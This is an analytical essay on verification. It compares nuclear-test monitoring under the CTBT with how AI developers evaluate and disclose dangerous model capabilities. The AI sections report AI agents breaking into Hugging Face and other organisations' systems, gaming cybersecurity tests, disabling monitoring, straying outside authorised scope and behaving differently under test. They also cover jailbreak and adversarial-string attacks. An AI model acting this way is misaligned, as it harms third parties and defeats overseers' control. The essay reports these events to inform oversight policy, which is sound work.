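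The size of the alleged test is just as uncertain. SWP multiplies the State Department's estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, the range usually given for decoupling in hard rock, to reach 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted chemical tests are smaller. This argument is circular, because the larger figure is correct only if China decoupled the explosion, which is part of the accusation. Without decoupling, ordinary explosives could produce the 3 to 15 tonnes that NORSAR estimates and Osugi cites.

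Decoupling is well established. Kitov recalls a Soviet test in a salt cavity that instruments outside the country did not detect. But he says hot gases can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismic stations miss. Nobody has announced finding such material from June 2020. The United States flies aircraft that could have collected it (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*). Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel, however, whether Washington had anything beyond the seismic readings, perhaps to protect its sources (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

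Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for America to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, though his energy secretary later ruled out nuclear explosions. Osugi considers the connection between the accusation and those plans unclear. Even if America had that motive, the accusation could still be true. SWP complains that China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. China probably could offer one, since its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, argues in the same *Allegations* article that more detailed data from more stations could settle the matter.

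The network succeeded at detection in June 2020, when a station in a third country recorded a tremor far below the size the network was built to catch. Nobody outside China disputes that the ground moved at 09:18. Governments disagree about whether the tremor was an earthquake or an explosion, whether an explosion would have been chemical or nuclear, and whether a nuclear experiment would have been subcritical. The CTBT permits subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Seismic stations can help answer the first question, but only radioactive material or access to the site could settle the other two.

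More comparison data may make the next such dispute easier to resolve. On 1 October 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment that used conventional explosives and was intended to help recognise decoupled nuclear tests. The experiment will help most if other countries also see the recordings.

### Why nobody can inspect the site

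Under the treaty, a state can ask another for clarification about a suspected nuclear test, directly or through the CTBTO, and request an on-site inspection if the answer does not satisfy it. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council must approve the inspection, so one country cannot send inspectors on its suspicion alone. The team would look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gas seeping from underground, and could eventually seek permission to drill.

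None of this is available yet, because the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states, those with nuclear weapons or reactors at the time of the negotiations, have all ratified it. By late 2026, 35 had. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. In total, the treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

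The monitoring stations can operate without the treaty in force because countries agreed to build and run them in advance. But inspections require a state to let foreigners onto its territory against its wishes, and only a treaty in force can oblige it to do so. Both parties to the 2020 dispute are among the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs to take effect. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, one of its objections was that nobody could properly verify a ban in China or Russia. The rejection helped prevent the inspections that would have done the most to meet that objection.

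The CTBTO rehearses inspections anyway. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in an exercise in Namibia in which one team played the inspectors and another played the inspected state. The organisers used no nuclear material but planted other evidence for the inspectors to find.

Even an inspection might not have settled the Lop Nur case. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 km across, so a single inspection could not have covered both of the positions the CTBTO gave. Inspectors would have looked for argon-37, a gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock. It has a half-life of 35 days, so they would have had to arrive within months of the event, but the United States made its accusation more than five years later. Only drilling into the right spot could now recover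 longer-lived debris.

Osugi suggests a milder measure in the treaty, under which states give notice of large chemical explosions so that others do not mistake them for nuclear tests. This would not have helped in 2020, because it covers explosions of 300 tonnes or more and the signal indicated about 10. Permanent instruments closer to the site would help more. Yeaw claims that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own test site in Nevada. The Biden administration invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to send observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

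## AI developers testing their own models for dangerous capabilities

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but an AI model that can plan a cyberattack gives off no such signal. While the developer keeps the model in-house, almost nobody except its staff and the people they invite can find the ability. They look for it with a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon. The developer is therefore both the hazard owner and the main examiner.

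### From a threat to a published finding

The developer controls every step of its own evaluation, and outsiders see more of some steps than of others.

| Step | Who decides | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Developer | The published wording of the danger level |
| Writing the tasks | Developer | Names and short descriptions of some tests |
| Drawing out the model's best performance | Developer's engineers | Scores, but seldom the effort behind them |
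| Comparing the result with the threshold | Developer | The conclusion and a summary of the reasons |
| Deciding what to do | Developer's executives | The release, the safeguards, and any delay the company mentions |
| Publishing | Developer | A *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model |

The threats a developer tests for come from its *safety framework*, a document stating which capability levels the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

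Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model is at CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons.

Staff then turn the wording into tasks. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI started with ExploitBench, which asks a model to write attacks that use known software flaws. Astra scored 100%, which might mean that it had seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a fresh set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two new flaws.

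Tasks about weapons are harder to write, since no tester can let a model build one. Anthropic used both automated tasks and studies that people run. One automated task, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, asked the model to design RNA sequences. When outside reviewers examined a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, they knew of no newer automated test for CB-2, according to *Review of the CB risk determination*. They noted that Anthropic's finding depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work.

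A model's first attempt at a task is a poor guide to the best it can do. Testers therefore give it tools, time and many tries, and switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, a process known as *elicitation*. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. A team that stopped at ten would probably report that the model could not do the task. Unless the team also published the number of attempts, readers of the system card could not distinguish this result from one based on a thousand attempts.

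Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. The threshold requires "many" critical systems, so OpenAI's staff had to judge whether success against these was enough, and decided that it was.

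In June 2026, Anthropic judged in the system card *Claude Fable 5* that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI decided to release Astra, but to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's collection of cyber *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model may stop some of the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI alone judged that the remaining risk was acceptable.

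On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level, and the company told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the finding on 1 September and named Astra its first model at that level. The warning came less than a day after the decision, which would satisfy the 24-hour rule for reporting outbreaks. But as with outbreaks, the time is counted from the owner's own decision, and outsiders cannot tell how long Astra had already had these capabilities.

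### Bad news that developers published

After the Astra warning, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back larger runs until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for the pause: the Astra results and an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed that when it simulated the July test conditions, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

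OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The case shows that a bad test result can stop a product, but it is weaker evidence that hazard owners report bad news, because the public heard of it through the Wall Street Journal, whose account Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

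Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September was more routine. Anthropic released the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had given Claude Opus 5 in July. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, the same wording it had used for Opus 5, which it judged to be below CB-2. A company that treats a model as dangerous does not have to prove that it is, so it has much less temptation to test badly. This approach works only while the company can afford the safeguards.

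These disclosures show that developers sometimes report against their interest, but not how often. Like the studies of outbreak reporting, a list of published findings leaves out whatever the owners kept quiet. Findings about cyberattacks can also benefit the developer, because the skills that make a model dangerous also make it useful to people who defend networks. A company that calls its model the first at the Critical level is therefore also advertising it. Anthropic's admission about Mythos 5 is better evidence of candour because there is no legitimate market for help with nerve agents.

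### A framework that its owner can rewrite

Unlike a state, which cannot change the International Health Regulations before deciding whether an outbreak is notifiable, an AI developer can change its own safety framework at any time. Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

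The new version also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a page of notes on the first model Anthropic tested under it. There was good reason for this, since that model scored at or near the maximum on many concrete tests, which makes a pass mark useless. Anthropic also began to publish regular Risk Reports covering all its models together, whereas a system card covers only one. Outsiders now get more information about risk but have a less fixed standard to hold the company to.

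Outsiders had treated Anthropic's promise to pause as evidence of what the company would do under pressure, but the company dropped it when the pressure came. The argument for dropping it is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

A later edit, in version 3.3 of the policy, bears more directly on a test result. Previously, CB-2 described a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that the model could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. But standing in for an expert is plainly harder than assisting one. The change appeared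 with the Opus 4.8 card in May, and in June Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder, though not impossible, to defend under the old wording.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result, and the new version may well be easier to test. Outsiders can compare the two versions only because the company published both.

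### Testing by invitation

An *external evaluator* is a body other than the developer that tests the developer's models. Most external evaluators that see a model before release do so because the developer lets them. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the testers of its o3 model included the American and British government institutes and private groups such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. They received early versions and the final release candidates.

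Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a state body but depends on the same kind of invitation. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of their first joint test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When testers tried jailbreaks, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

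METR's testing of o3 is the best example of an outsider adding something important. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had little time with the model and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. About fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. These were different models, so METR did not predict the break-in, but it had described the tendency to cheat that led to it.

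Testing a model just before release comes too late for some hazards. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before customers use it, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

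METR tried a broader approach in early 2026. Several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they monitored those models. Each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The terms vary a good deal, and the table compares three arrangements as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

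| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems | A review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow scope | Free conversation only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
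| Who may publish | METR, without approval | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Apollo, subject to redactions |

Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. The rule is clever because a company that hides an embarrassing fact as a trade secret risks having its evaluator say publicly that the removal was unjustified. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR appears to have bargained well.

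OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI's other three assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

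Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It seemed to her that only two of the four assessors had permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both companies still hold the models, and either could end these arrangements because they are voluntary.

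An evaluator can have other business with the developer it assesses, much as the private firms running China's air-monitoring stations won other contracts from the cities they measured. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need and rules out their holding shares in the developer.

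### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. A developer must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

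Under SB 53, a dangerous test result alone does not trigger an urgent reporting deadline. If a company finds that an unreleased model can write novel cyberattacks, and nothing has yet gone wrong, it can report the finding in its next quarterly summary. OpenAI's warning about Astra, a day after the finding, therefore seems to have gone beyond what the law requires.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits from 2028.

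The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The WHO has no comparable right to enter a hospital, and the test-ban organisation cannot yet inspect a suspected site. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission has less power over models that developers use only internally.

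At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but they still largely choose what those outsiders may see.

Congress has passed no comprehensive federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

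Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and report any imminent risk they found to it within 72 hours. Both evaluators and developers would then have a duty to warn. The bill would also override some state laws on audits and incident reporting, so it would remove some duties while creating one for evaluators.

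### Why a developer might report, or not look

In the model of outbreak reporting, a government reports an outbreak if the extra cost of reporting, *S* − *R*, is no more than the value of the help it gets. The same condition applies to developers, though its terms change.

The sanction, *S*, includes lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. It also includes the burden of following the developer's own framework, which no government faces. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it owed the public stronger safeguards and a slower release.

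Self-reporting can also expose a developer to legal action. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that his complaint drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. If he is right, other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), so silence would not have kept the company out of court either.

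A developer that reports a dangerous capability has less to gain from outside help than a health ministry that reports an outbreak and can receive vaccines. Outside testers may find a flaw in the developer's safeguards, and after a cyber warning other firms can patch their software before attackers use the model, but most of that benefit goes to other people.

Restrictions on suspicion, *R*, fall on developers that have reported nothing, and include the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the whole industry and customers' wariness. OpenAI was already under suspicion in August after the Hugging Face incident, so its warning about Astra did it less additional harm than it would have a year earlier.

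As an invented example, suppose an accident would cost the developer $5 billion and outside help would cut the probability of an accident from 3% to 2%. The help is worth 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. If a report would cost $200 million in delays and lawsuits, the developer stays silent.

Penalties for silence can change the result if they are large enough. In this example, the developer saves 150 by keeping quiet, so California's maximum penalty of 1 for a single violation makes no difference. A European fine of 3% on a turnover of 20,000 would be 600, which would be enough if the developer thought it had at least a 25% chance of paying it in full.

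A developer has less reason to pay for a thorough study if it would lose by reporting the findings, just as a government has less reason to buy laboratories if it would lose by reporting what they detect.

Developers' incentive to test less hard is probably weak in cybersecurity, because the tests measure abilities the company sells and no firm wants to underestimate its product. It is a more serious concern for chemical and biological weapons, where finding a dangerous capability can only hurt the developer. There is no evidence that Anthropic has tested less hard in those areas, and its use of slow, expensive studies with people suggests it has not. But a developer could weaken its tests without faking results, by stopping after ten attempts or setting a threshold that is harder to reach.

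### Self-evaluation or audit

One argument for leaving evaluation to developers is that they have better access to their models. Their staff can test a model throughout training and inspect its internals, and they know how to get the best performance from it. An outside team first has to learn how to do that, and METR had relatively little time to do so with o3. Another argument is that few people have the skills to evaluate models, and many of them already work for the developers.

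Secrecy is another reason. Detailed results on weapons would help anyone who wanted to build one, and training details are valuable to competitors. Anthropic gives both as reasons it cannot publish everything it knows.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that much of the evidence must stay secret, so they argue that someone independent has to see it on the public's behalf. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. The researchers want auditors to use non-public information to check developers' safety claims, and to examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally. At present, they write, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use such information.

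Their proposal also deals with who pays. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting work. A separate body would audit the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that would win business from the proposal, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but the argument does not depend on their good faith. Experience with China's air monitors also supports the concern about payment.

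Under the proposal, developers would still need to evaluate their own models, since auditors would mostly check evidence the developers had produced. Auditors would add the most where the reporting condition gives a developer reason to do less. They could ask how many attempts it took to get a score, which results the company left out, and why a threshold had changed since the last model.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first matched best practice when they wrote. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's word. METR's presence inside Anthropic looks like a step towards the second level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the third nor the fourth is yet feasible.

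## What outsiders can detect about an AI developer's models

Embedded evaluators and auditors see only what the developer or the law allows. Other outsiders can detect only what leaves the company. Sick travellers can reveal an outbreak and seismic waves can reveal an earthquake, but an ability inside an unreleased model gives no outward sign until the model uses it.

Outsiders can learn something about an AI developer's models without the developer's permission. They can test its released products, hear from its staff or from journalists, watch its data centres, and notice when one of its models breaks into their own systems.

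### Testing a released model uninvited

Anyone with an account can test a model that a developer sells. In 2023, without being asked by any company, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University developed odd strings of text that made freely downloadable models answer harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial products.

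Outsiders' tests of public models measure each model together with its safeguards. If a chatbot refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester cannot tell whether the underlying model could answer it, which is why developers switch the safeguards off in their own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did to three outside organisations that year. If so, someone testing only the public versions would not have seen that behaviour.

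An outside tester works on the developer's equipment, so the developer can log every question, close the account, or replace the model without notice. Most developers' terms forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, so a tester who looks hard for dangerous abilities risks losing the account or being sued.

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish outside testers who act in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour, under which companies would not sue researchers who followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, under which companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also called for a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to pass reports to every developer whose models might have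 the same flaws.

If AI companies promised not to ban researchers for testing their models, people with bad intentions could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, which would help but would favour testers with institutional backing. A company could also keep its filters for the most dangerous chemical and biological questions while promising not to ban anyone for asking them. Testers would then not risk a ban, but they would still not learn what the model can do without its filters.

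*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's official advisers, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. The state's AI law, SB 53, included the whistleblower protection and incident reporting but not the safe harbour.

Outsiders can test a model most thoroughly when its developer publishes it for anyone to download. They can then remove the safeguards, make as many attempts as they can afford, and keep the results private until they are ready to publish. But the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so outsiders who find a danger this way find it too late to stop the release.

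None of this applies to a model that a company keeps to itself. The model that carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was an internal research prototype. OpenAI never intended to release it, so no customer could have tested it.

### What staff and journalists can disclose

Employees can know what an unreleased model is able to do, and of these channels, only disclosure by an employee can reveal a test result before anyone has used the ability. But employees have had strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They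 argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

SB 53 partly fills that gap. It forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer in another department, a contractor, or a safety researcher who goes to the press would have to rely on other laws. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in Congress that would cover contractors too. The European Union's general whistleblower directive, which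 the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The standard of "specific and substantial danger" would be hard to apply early on. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The break-in that made the danger clear came seven weeks later. Before then, a team member who wanted to warn the authorities would have had to argue that the internet access threatened a catastrophe, which California's law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

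Journalists mostly publish what somebody else has noticed. In May 2026, Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models' hacking skills for several developers. Irregular told Google about the incident in late July. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google made it public only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. By then Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities. Google thought the public did not need to know because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

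Google's argument has some merit, because a company that published every harmless slip would make the serious ones harder to notice. But outsiders had to accept Google's word that the slip was harmless. The same testing problem had let other developers' models into real systems, and prompt disclosure would have helped people see how widespread the problem was.

Reporters can usually get documents only if someone leaks them or a public body releases them. Senator Fatima Payman asked the Australian government for its records, so the public has an almost hourly account of how OpenAI's break-in at a government website came to light. Ministers tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's internal messages from the same weeks remain private.

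### What data centres reveal

A developer cannot easily hide the buildings where it trains its models. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of large data centres from building permits and satellite images, partly by counting the cooling units.

If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site holds about 70,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets useful work from 40% of that, the site performs about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which SB 53 begins to cover a model, in about six weeks.

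An observer could conclude that the owner has the means to train such a model, but not that it has done so, because the owner might have used the same building during those six weeks to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments.

The link between a developer's computing power and its models' ability weakens with time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a result that takes six weeks at a given site today would take about five days there in two years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one, despite American limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders judging DeepSeek by its chip supply would probably have expected a weaker model.

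Research on how states might check one another's compliance with an AI agreement focuses heavily on computing, because it is the part of AI development that outsiders can count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten methods. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. These can help find an undeclared data centre. The other five depend on inspections or on rules about the chips.

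*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat every approach in use. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker, and the analysis covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

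Part of such a system could work by sampling. A developer would declare and keep records of all the work its chips do, and an inspector would re-run randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results matched the records. If secret training took up 1% of the chips' time, the probability that a sample of *n* pieces would include some of it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 pieces and 95% for 300. The method fails if the developer owns chips that the inspector does not know about, so researchers also want to track chips from the factory.

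A perfect inspection of the chips would establish which computations took place, but not what the resulting model could do. Learning that would still require dangerous-capability evaluations. An agreement that allowed the release of powerful models only after testing would therefore have to give inspectors access to the models as well as the chips.

### Hugging Face notices an intruder

When a model breaks into someone else's computers, its ability has an effect outside the company that developed it. In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face staff discovered that an intruder had been in part of their systems over the weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. Within four days, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, closed the way in and warned its users.

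Hugging Face could not tell whose model had breached its infrastructure. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a downloadable model without safeguards. The breach came from OpenAI's testing of its own models with their safeguards reduced. On 20 July, an AI incident monitor maintained by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, carried an entry titled *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). Its description named Hugging Face as the victim but did not name a developer.

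Tracing the attack to OpenAI took records from both companies. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later an internal monitor at OpenAI raised an alert. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its own agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role the next day. If it had said nothing, Hugging Face might have needed the police, to whom it had reported the attack, to find out who was responsible.

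Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It used AI tools to sort more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands, so it switched to a downloadable model running on its own machines. A victim without that option would have depended on AI developers for its investigation of an AI attack.

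### Five cases in 2026

The table compares the Hugging Face attack with four other disclosures. "Not stated" means that the company statements and news reports gave no date.

| Case | Event | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Those affected learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July, with the attack at its height from the 11th | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | Noticed it themselves; learned the source by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
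| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | Late September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April onwards | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic had not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Irregular | Late July | Not stated | 18 September |
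| One outside service (Meta) | Not stated | Irregular | Not stated, but by 5 August | Not stated | 5 August |

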